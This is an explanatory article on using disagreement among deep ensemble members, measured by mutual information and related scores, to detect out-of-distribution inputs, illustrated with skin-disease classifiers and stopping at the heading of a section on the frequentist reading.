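# Ensemble disagreement as a signal of out-of-distribution inputs

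## What are ensembles, uncertainty and out-of-distribution inputs?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that all perform the same task. One proposed use of ensembles is to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. If several neural networks trained on the same data make different predictions for a new input, that input may be OOD. Detection would be useful because an ordinary classifier returns an answer for any input, even an OOD one.

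Suppose developers train a classifier on photographs of eight skin diseases, and a user accidentally gives it a photograph of the carpet. The classifier has one output for each disease and none for "not skin", so it returns a disease and may assign it a probability of 99%.

Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, measured a more realistic version of this mistake. They ran an open competition in which 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 images of eight skin diseases. The test images also included diagnoses absent from the training data, which entrants could assign to a ninth category, "not trained". The algorithms put 6% of these images in the right category, compared with 26% for expert dermatologists, although the algorithms did better than the experts on most of the diseases they had trained on. The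 top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of the images from untrained categories as malignant, and in a clinic many of those labels would have led to needless biopsies.

Pictures that differ from the training data are common outside the laboratory. Han, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea*, analysed 1.69 million requests to a public skin-disease app. They note that most such photographs are taken with phones and ordinary cameras, often by untrained people, and suspect that the resulting out-of-distribution inputs lower the algorithm's performance in real use.

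### From scores to probabilities

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. A larger logit favours its class, but logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $p_k$ is the resulting probability. With three classes (say mole, eczema and melanoma) and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their sum is 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

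Entropy condenses those probabilities into a single number for how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. In the example, the three terms are 0.27, 0.34 and 0.22, which sum to 0.83 nats. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. For three classes, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

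| Logits (mole, eczema, melanoma) | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 6, 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.06 |
| −6, −11, −12 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.06 |

The last two rows have identical probabilities because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Every logit in the bottom row is strongly negative, which could mean "none of these fits", but the softmax still gives "mole" 99%. The probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, even when the input is a photograph of a carpet. The classifier can spread its probability evenly over the diseases, which would look like doubt, but the formula doesn't require this.

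### How a deep ensemble is made

Training a neural network starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually, using small batches of data in random order. Repeating the process with new random weights and a new data order produces a network with different final weights but usually similar accuracy. A deep ensemble consists of a few networks trained in separate runs like these.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes how to train and use a deep ensemble. Each member trains independently on the whole dataset, with a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has this property. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities. For example, if an ensemble's two members give melanoma probabilities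 of 0.9 and 0.5, the ensemble gives it 0.7.

Bagging is an older way to make ensemble members differ. Each member trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. A sample the same size as the original dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and shuffled data made the members differ enough. The members of a deep ensemble therefore differ because of chance in training. The loss is computed only on the training data, and no part of it rewards the members for differing on other inputs.

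The original method uses five networks by default. Its inventors tried between 5 and 15 and, according to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), saw a clear gain over a single network at 5 and little further gain beyond 10. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, also gives five as the common choice. The main reason not to use more is the computation and memory required, which for five networks is already five times that of one.

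Using an ensemble does not guarantee that a system will detect unfamiliar inputs. The top three teams in the skin competition all used ensembles, but the leading entries as a group still did badly on unfamiliar diseases.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of benchmarks, gives a more exact definition. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. A photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals because that picture with the label "car" could not appear in the animal data.

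Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways, and the distinction matters when judging any detector. Semantic shift means the input belongs to a new class, while covariate shift means a familiar class has changed in appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a vision system that encounters a bicycle when "bicycle" is not among its categories, and covariate shift with one that encounters familiar categories at night.

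Most benchmarks count only new classes as OOD. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a blurry photograph of a dog is in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, because the right output is still "dog". *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule, but *DisCoPatch* (2025) also counts corrupted pictures of known classes as OOD. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a third definition, under which any image the model gets wrong is OOD. Whether a score should flag blurry dogs therefore depends on the definition. The same is true for most of the photographs that worry Han and colleagues, which include badly lit pictures of ordinary rashes.

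Benchmarks also grade OOD inputs by their distance from the training data. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the same benchmark suite, defines near-OOD data as differing only in class, and far-OOD data as also differing plainly in appearance. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. For a classifier trained on it, pictures of apples and bottles are near-OOD, while handwritten digits, patches of texture and landscapes are far-OOD.

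For the skin classifier, the carpet is far-OOD and an unfamiliar skin disease is near-OOD. The unfamiliar disease is harder to catch and more important. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses a collection with 26 common conditions that had at least 100 cases each and another 199 that were too rare to train on, some with a single case. Together, such rare conditions made up about a fifth of the larger set of cases behind the study. A system that flagged them could decline to diagnose and refer the patient to a clinician.

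The labels "near" and "far" are assigned differently for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they depend on the content of the pictures. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, which makes similarity hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" therefore partly means "difficult" on ImageNet, and detectors are expected to do worse on the near datasets.

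### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

If you toss a fair coin ten thousand times, about half the tosses come up heads. The best forecast for the next toss is 50%, and another ten thousand tosses will not improve it. The forecast is also 50% for a coin that may be bent and that nobody has ever tossed, because there is no reason to favour either side. But a few dozen tosses could change that forecast a good deal.

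The first coin illustrates aleatoric uncertainty, which people attribute to randomness in the outcome and more data would not remove. The additional doubt about the second coin is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and more data could remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but can look up the meaning of the word in a dictionary.

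The two forecasts have the same entropy, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats, so the entropy of a single prediction does not distinguish the coins. For a skin classifier, the fair coin is like a mole whose photograph does not show whether it is malignant, however many similar moles are in the training data. The untossed coin is like a disease with no training examples. Only the second case should count as a sign of unfamiliarity, so people who want to detect OOD inputs look for a measure of epistemic uncertainty specifically.

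The distinction is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the meaning of "reducible" becomes unclear when examined closely, Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, and some researchers reject it outright.

### How to score a detector

An OOD detector assigns each input a score, and its user picks a threshold above which to raise the alarm. To test one, researchers score a set of in-distribution inputs and a set of OOD inputs and see how well the scores separate the two. Suppose a higher score means "less familiar", and the results are these:

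- Twenty in-distribution photographs score 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38, plus one odd case at 90.
- Five OOD photographs score 11, 31, 50, 70 and 95.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. With 20 in-distribution photographs and 5 OOD ones, there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs to compare. The OOD photograph with a score of 11 scores higher than 5 of the in-distribution ones, the one at 31 scores higher than 15, those at 50 and 70 score higher than 19 each, and the one at 95 scores higher than all 20. The total is 78 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but it gives little information about how any one of them would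 perform in use.

FPR@95 does fix a threshold. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and FPR@95 is the share of one kind of input that the detector gets wrong when it gets 95% of the other kind right. Lower is better. Researchers disagree about which kind to call positive, and that choice determines which error FPR@95 counts. Yang and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as the positives, so the threshold must accept 95% of them. Here that is 19 of 20, so the threshold can be 40. A false positive is then a missed alarm, an OOD input that the detector accepts as familiar. The detector accepts the photographs at 11 and 31, which are two of the five OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is 40%.

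Zhang and colleagues, in the later version of the same benchmark, call OOD inputs positive instead. The detector must now catch at least 95% of the five OOD photographs, which means all five, so the threshold drops to 11. A false positive is now a familiar photograph flagged as OOD. Fifteen of the twenty familiar photographs score 11 or more, so FPR@95 is 75%. The scores have not changed, and AUROC is 0.78 under both conventions. Anyone comparing FPR@95 figures between papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

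Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs may be. With its threshold at 40 and the same error rates, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms and 6 correct ones on 1,000 photographs of which 10 are OOD. Even when a detector has a respectable AUROC, most of the photographs it flags for a clinician can be of ordinary rashes.

Many quantities can serve as the out-of-distribution score, including the entropy of a single network's prediction. Another is how much the predictions of a deep ensemble's members differ. Researchers usually compute this disagreement as mutual information and interpret it as epistemic uncertainty. The proposal is to flag an input as out-of-distribution when the members disagree about it.

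## How is disagreement between models measured?

Mutual information measures disagreement by comparing the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction with the entropies of its members' separate predictions.

### Two entropies and the gap between them

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members and the task has $K$ classes. Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, and let $\bar p_k$ be the average of that probability over all the members. The calculation has three steps:

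1. Average the members' predictions and take the entropy of the result, $H(\bar p)$. This is the ensemble entropy.
2. Take the entropy of each member's own prediction, $H(p_m)$, and average these entropies. This is the mean member entropy.
3. Subtract the mean member entropy from the ensemble entropy.

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

People usually interpret ensemble entropy as total uncertainty and mean member entropy as the aleatoric part. If half of all moles that look a certain way are malignant, each well-trained member should give a probability near 0.5, so that uncertainty appears in both terms and cancels when the second is subtracted from the first. People interpret the remainder, which comes from differences between the members, as epistemic uncertainty.

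The table gives four examples with five members and two classes, melanoma and harmless mole. All entropies are in nats.

| Members' probabilities of melanoma | Ensemble entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 |
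| 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.683 | 0.010 |

When all five members give each of the two classes a probability of 0.5, the ensemble entropy is at its maximum, but the mutual information is zero because their predictions are identical.

The mutual information in the bottom row is about sixty times smaller than in the row above, because each member is nearly as unsure as the average. Two members lean towards melanoma, two lean towards a harmless mole and one is neutral, so a count of their votes would show about as much conflict as the three-against-two split above. Mutual information is large only when members are individually confident and contradict one another. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used the measure to choose pictures of galaxies for labelling, states that "Confident disagreement between possible models leads to high mutual information."

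Mutual information also can't exceed the ensemble entropy, since the formula only subtracts from it. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that a confident averaged prediction therefore guarantees a low score. If all five members give a photograph of a carpet a 0.99 probability of melanoma, the photograph scores zero, the same as a clear case of melanoma would.

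### Disagreement as distance from the average

The same number can be written as an average distance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $p$ is from a distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Now take the divergence of each member's prediction from the averaged prediction, and average over the members. Splitting the logarithm gives two terms:

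$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \ln p_{m,k} \;-\; \sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

Disagreement between models can be measured by mutual information, which is the entropy of the ensemble minus the mean entropy of its members. *Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) describes this calculation as comparing each model with a "consensus" model.

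In the three-against-two example, the average probability of melanoma is 0.598. The three members at 0.99 are each 0.46 nats from this average, and the two at 0.01 are each 0.85 nats from it. The average of the five distances is 0.62 nats, as before.

This form also explains why mutual information is never negative. For any positive number $x$, $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = q_k/p_k$ gives

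$$-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \sum_k (q_k - p_k) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Every distance is therefore zero or more, and so is their average. The average is zero only if each member's prediction equals the averaged prediction, which means all the members give the same probabilities.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the sum of these distances instead of their average. The sum is $M$ times the mutual information, so it ranks inputs in the same order.

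### The upper bound and the bias of small ensembles

Mutual information is at most the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of members, whichever is smaller:

$$I \le \ln \min(K, M)$$

The number of classes limits disagreement because the ensemble entropy cannot exceed $\ln K$. The number of members also limits it, because each member contributes a share $1/M$ of the average, so $\bar p_k$ is at least $p_{m,k}/M$. The ratio inside each logarithm is then at most $M$, so no member's distance from the average can exceed $\ln M$.

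With ImageNet's thousand classes, ensemble entropy can reach 6.91 nats, but the mutual information of five members cannot exceed 1.61. With two classes the bound is 0.693, which five members cannot reach because they cannot split evenly. Their maximum is 0.673, when three are certain of one class and two are certain of the other. A threshold that suits one ensemble may therefore be wrong for an ensemble of another size.

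Small ensembles also tend to underestimate disagreement. The five members are a sample of the networks that the same training procedure could produce, and *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes disagreement within such a sample from disagreement across the whole distribution. Suppose half of all possible networks would assign an input a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01. The mutual information is 0.64 across the whole distribution, but it averages only 0.53 for five randomly drawn networks and 0.32 for two.

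The average prediction of a small ensemble is usually more lopsided than that of the full population of models. Entropy falls as the average moves away from an even split, so the ensemble entropy tends to be too low. The mean member entropy has no such bias, so the difference between the two is also too low on average. When members differ only slightly, an ensemble of $M$ members misses about $1/M$ of the disagreement, so five members capture about 80% of it and ten capture about 90%.

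A uniform shortfall would not hurt detection, which depends on how inputs rank against one another. Chance is a bigger problem because, in the example, all five networks would happen to give the same answer in one ensemble out of sixteen, and that ensemble's score for the input would be zero.

The number and choice of ensemble members seem to have only a modest effect on average measured uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) reports fairly stable uncertainty values for ensembles of 2 to 50 members on a tabular dataset. For image classifiers, it reports averages over every possible group of five from ten networks. These were also robust, except in some especially noisy settings, such as training on 1% of the data. Even when the averages are stable, the score for an individual input can still be off by chance.

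### From choosing experiments to detecting unfamiliar inputs

The measure is much older than deep ensembles. Lindley (1956) used it in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* to compare experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Drawing on Claude Shannon's information theory, he defined it as the average amount by which an experiment's result reduces the entropy of the probability distribution over the unknown quantity.

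*On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) gives several equivalent forms of the measure. The expected fall in the entropy of the unknown quantity equals the expected KL divergence between its distributions after and before the result, and both equal the mutual information between the result and the unknown quantity. A single surprising result can leave an experimenter less certain, but the average fall in entropy over possible results cannot be negative.

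For an ensemble, the "experiment" is finding out the true label, and the unknown quantity is which member is right. Take the three-against-two example again and give each member an initial weight of 0.2, for an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the member gave to the true label, divided by the average probability of that label:

- If the label is melanoma, the three members at 0.99 rise to a weight of 0.33 each, and the other two fall to 0.003.
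- If the label is harmless mole, the two members at 0.01 rise to 0.49 each, and the other three fall to 0.005.

The average remaining entropy, weighted by the ensemble's probability for each label, is 0.99 nats. This is 0.62 nats below the initial 1.61, the same mutual information as before. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) uses this ratio of probabilities to connect disagreement with learning. When all the members give the label the same probability, every ratio is 1, so observing the label changes nothing.

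In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), MacKay applied the idea to learning systems that choose their own training data. He derived three criteria, each for learning about something different, and warned that they all assume the set of hypotheses is correct, which he thought might be their main weakness. The assumption fails when a skin classifier receives a picture of a carpet, because none of its labels is right and there is no reason to give one ensemble member more weight than another.

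In machine learning, the measure came to be used mainly for active learning, which means choosing which examples to label. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains that the same quantity appeared in 1998 in query-by-committee, a non-Bayesian method. This method calculates the KL divergence between each model's prediction and the average prediction of a committee of models, then selects the examples with the most disagreement for labeling.

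Lindley's form is hard to calculate for a large model. It requires the entropy of a distribution over all the model's parameters, which may number in the millions, and a fresh update for every possible label of every candidate example. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by using the symmetry of mutual information. What the label reveals about the parameters equals what the parameters reveal about the label:

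$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H[\theta \mid y, x, D] \;=\; H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta]$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $D$ for the data so far, $x$ for the candidate input, $y$ for its unknown label, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. The left side is Lindley's expected fall in entropy. The right side contains only entropies over the labels. Replacing the average over $\theta$ with an average over ensemble members gives the formula at the start of this section. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) and applied it to Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models, rather than to neural networks.

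*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) notes that people often use the BALD score even when they do not update their models by Bayes' rule. It also criticises BALD for ignoring which inputs the model will later need to make predictions on. This is a drawback when labelling on a limited budget, which may be spent on unusual inputs, but it matters much less when the goal is to find those inputs.

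Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used the formula to split a neural network's total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. In one test they trained on 750 points concentrated in three regions, with few points in between and noise that varied across the inputs. Mutual information was highest where data was scarce, which suggests it could detect unfamiliar inputs. Total entropy did not distinguish these regions from the rest.

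In another of their tests, an agent moved around a simulated square and jumped back to the start whenever it crossed one edge. Data was scarcest in one corner, but mutual information was highest in a different corner, next to that edge, where the motion was harder to learn. Depeweg and colleagues regarded this as a success, since more data would help most in the second corner. But it complicates the use of mutual information for OOD detection, because the input with the highest mutual information may not be the least familiar.

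*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) supports the link between mutual information and missing data. It proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, mutual information shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when the number of training examples $n$ is large, so doubling the data roughly halves it.

Between about 2016 and 2018, researchers began using the measure as a score for unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more about letters that looked less like digits. This was only an illustration, and they used ensemble entropy for their main comparison of known and unknown classes.

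Smith and Gal argued more directly for using mutual information as a detector. They wanted to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and suspected that these lie away from natural images. Ensemble entropy rises on unnatural images, but it also rises on an ordinary digit that could be a 1 or a 7, which would cause false alarms. Mutual information should stay low on the ambiguous digit because the models all split their probability between 1 and 7 in a similar way. Smith and Gal used Monte Carlo dropout instead of separately trained networks. This method makes repeated predictions with one network, switching off a random selection of its units each time.

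According to Smith and Gal, earlier work on adversarial examples paid little attention to the choice of score. One group used mutual information, another mean member entropy and a third variance.

### Other measures of disagreement

Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish the method that produces an ensemble from the measure that summarises its predictions. Most measures work with any ensemble, so researchers can swap mutual information for another measure without retraining the models.

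**Variance** is the simplest alternative. Smith and Gal give the version that averages over the classes:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_{m,k} - \bar p_k)^2$$

They show that variance is, up to a constant, the leading term when one expands mutual information as a series, which may explain why it works fairly well in practice. The two treat rare classes differently, however. When members differ only slightly, mutual information is close to

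$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k})}{\bar p_k}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_m$ is the variance across members. The theorem in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* has the same form. Dividing by the average probability gives more weight to disagreement about unlikely classes. A given variance counts 25 times as much for a class with an average probability of 0.02 as for one with 0.5, whereas $\hat\sigma^2$ counts both equally.

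**Label-wise variance** keeps the classes separate. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, treat each class as a yes-or-no question and split its variance into two parts:

$$\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k}(1-p_{m,k}) + \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k})$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about class $k$. On the right, the average over members is the aleatoric part and the variance across members is the epistemic part. For one scan of a cancer patient, the ensemble had negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but substantial uncertainty about lung cancer and lymphoma. A single score for the whole scan would not show which diagnoses needed more training data.

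Summing the epistemic parts over all classes gives one score per input. This score is $K$ times $\hat\sigma^2$, so the two rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC. Sale and colleagues prefer it to mutual information partly because it satisfies more of the axioms proposed for such measures. They also define a label-wise KL score, which takes the members' average KL divergence from the mean for each yes-or-no question and adds up the results. In their tests, all three performed similarly as OOD scores.

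Variance can also measure disagreement when models predict a quantity, such as a temperature, instead of a class. Depeweg and colleagues treat the variance of the members' mean predictions as epistemic uncertainty and the average of the members' predicted variances as aleatoric uncertainty.

**Expected pairwise divergence** compares members with one another instead of with their average:

$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p_j)$$

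Unlike mutual information, pairwise divergence has no upper limit. In the three-against-two example, it is 2.70 nats. If the members became more certain, with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, it would double to about 5.5, while mutual information would rise only from 0.62 to 0.67. It can therefore distinguish between degrees of extreme disagreement, but one very confident member that disagrees with the rest can dominate it.

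Gillis and Trappenberg also list pairwise versions based on Jensen–Shannon divergence and cross-entropy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of two members is the mutual information of an ensemble containing only those two, so it cannot exceed ln 2. Cross-entropy adds a member's own entropy to its KL divergence from another, so it includes the ambiguity that mutual information removes.

| Measure | Members at 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | Members from 0.60 to 0.40 | Maximum for five members and two classes |
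|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.62 | 0.010 | 0.67 |
| Variance, summed over classes | 0.46 | 0.010 | 0.48 |
| Expected pairwise KL divergence | 2.70 | 0.025 | None |

**Disagreement between logits** uses the scores from before the softmax. Raina takes each member's logit for the class that the ensemble predicts, and replaces any that is zero or negative with a tiny positive number. Calling the result $z_m$, he divides it by the total over all members to get a weight, $\eta_m = z_m / \sum_j z_j$. The disagreement score is

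$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_m \eta_m^2}$$

Despite the measure's name, a high value means agreement. The measure equals $M$ when all the logits are the same and approaches 1 when one member's logit is much larger than the others. Raina also proposes the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_m \eta_m \ln \eta_m$, which is also high when members agree, and the standard deviation of $\ln z_m$, which is high when they disagree.

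These scores can detect differences that the softmax removes. Suppose five members have melanoma logits of 14, 12, 8, 4 and 2, and each member's "harmless mole" logit is 4.6 lower. Every member gives melanoma a probability of 0.99, so mutual information, variance and pairwise divergence are all zero. But the weights are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, so $D$ is 3.8 instead of 5.

It is less clear that such a difference indicates an unfamiliar input. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the cross-entropy loss does not directly fix their overall level, and separately trained members might differ in level on familiar photographs too. Raina tested the scores on 500 samples from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, rather than on a handful of separately trained networks.

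## Why should models disagree about unfamiliar inputs?

The case for using disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs has four premises:

1. The training loss penalises wrong predictions on the training data, so it pushes the members towards agreement on inputs like those.
2. The loss covers no other inputs, so nothing forces the members to agree elsewhere.
3. Each member starts from different random weights, so away from the data the members end up computing different things.
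4. Those differences reach the output probabilities, from which people calculate mutual information.

For example, suppose a small classifier distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles using two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the difference between its logits is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The second number is the brightness of one corner of the picture, which is black in every training photograph, so $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. Gradient descent changes $w_2$ in proportion to $x_2$, so $w_2$ keeps its random starting value. If five ensemble members start with $w_2$ at 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3, they can still make identical predictions on the training photographs. But for an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, their probabilities of melanoma are 0.95, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.05, and the mutual information is 0.25 nats.

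Disagreement in the same classifier would be a much weaker signal if the starting values were ten times smaller. The members would fit the training data just as well, but the mutual information for the new input would be only 0.005 nats. Many developers use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training. Here it would shrink $w_2$ until the members agreed about the new input too.

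Training does not guarantee the third premise, that random starts lead to different predictions away from the data, because it pushes members neither to agree nor to disagree there. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that detection works only if the plausible models agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones, and that people often take this for granted. The fourth premise is not guaranteed either, since members with very different logits can give identical probabilities.

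### Do random starts lead to different solutions?

There is good evidence that separately trained models disagree, at least for image classifiers. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks repeatedly on CIFAR-10 and found that the weights from separate runs were almost unrelated. Networks with different weights can still compute the same function (reordering the units in a layer, for example, changes the list of weights but not the output), so the researchers also compared predictions. Networks from separate runs disagreed much more than snapshots from a single run or variants made by perturbing one trained network.

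They then tried the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which are OOD. The divergence among five networks was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run and 0.034 for one of the perturbation methods. Their formula makes this divergence five times the mutual information, so even the separate runs reached only about 0.08 nats out of a possible 1.61. These figures compare ways of building an ensemble on the same unfamiliar pictures, so they don't show whether networks disagree more on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, which is what a detector needs.

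Fort and colleagues also separated the two sources of chance in training, the random starting weights and the order of the data. Both made the predictions differ, but the starting weights mattered more. Separately trained networks still made overlapping mistakes, so they disagreed less often than they would have if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two networks that were each 90% accurate on ten classes would give different labels to about 19% of pictures.

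Some of the variation from random initialization may not help detection. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) identifies two sources of initialization noise in very wide networks and reports that removing unhelpful noise can improve OOD detection.

### The Bayesian reading

Most attempts to justify the argument treat the members as stand-ins for a Bayesian calculation. This calculation starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights before training. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards weights that fit the training labels well, which gives the posterior, $p(w \mid D)$. The prediction is then an average over every possible setting:

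$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so a deep ensemble approximates it with an average over a few trained networks. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes this as replacing the whole posterior with a few equally weighted points, each at one of its local peaks. If those points represent the posterior well, the ensemble's mutual information approximates the Bayesian quantity behind BALD.

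Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that an ensemble of separately trained networks is a good approximation to Bayesian model averaging. The training data leave most large networks underdetermined, so many different settings of the weights fit well, and the resulting functions differ more on inputs farther from the data. Many methods that people call Bayesian explore only one basin, a region of weights from which training leads to the same solution. Networks from one basin tend to make nearly the same predictions, whereas separate training runs reach several basins.

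One test used a small regression problem where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, could come close to the exact answer. In the gaps between clusters of data, an ensemble of 50 networks was about as uncertain as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A standard single-basin method was far too confident there, and drawing more samples from it did not help.

Wilson and Izmailov aim for an accurate average prediction, which they think ensemble members can achieve by covering different functions. They do not claim that the members are true samples from the posterior. Their argument supports OOD detection less strongly than it supports prediction, because mutual information also depends on how the members' predictions spread around their average.

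*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) shows how the members of a deep ensemble differ from posterior samples. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the probability of a member ending at a particular minimum of the loss equals the probability that its random start lies in that minimum's basin. If 90% of starts lead to one minimum and 10% to another that fits the data better, about 90% of members will end at the worse one, whereas the posterior could favour the better one. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

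The difference may matter little in practice. Wild and colleagues also built ensembles with a firmer theoretical basis, and no method was consistently best across eight regression datasets. They attribute this to a network's loss having far more minima than an ensemble has members, so that each member settles in a different minimum whichever method is used.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reply that ensembles are exactly Bayesian if the prior is learned from the data instead of fixed in advance. A best-fitting prior puts all its probability on weights that fit the training data as well as possible. Since all those weights fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. A deep ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is one such prior.

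This result justifies calling ensembles Bayesian, but it doesn't explain why their members should disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Infinitely many priors meet the condition, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not identify which gives the best uncertainty estimates. Five copies of one perfectly trained network would also qualify, even though their mutual information would be zero for every input. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe deep ensembles as lacking the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

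### The frequentist reading

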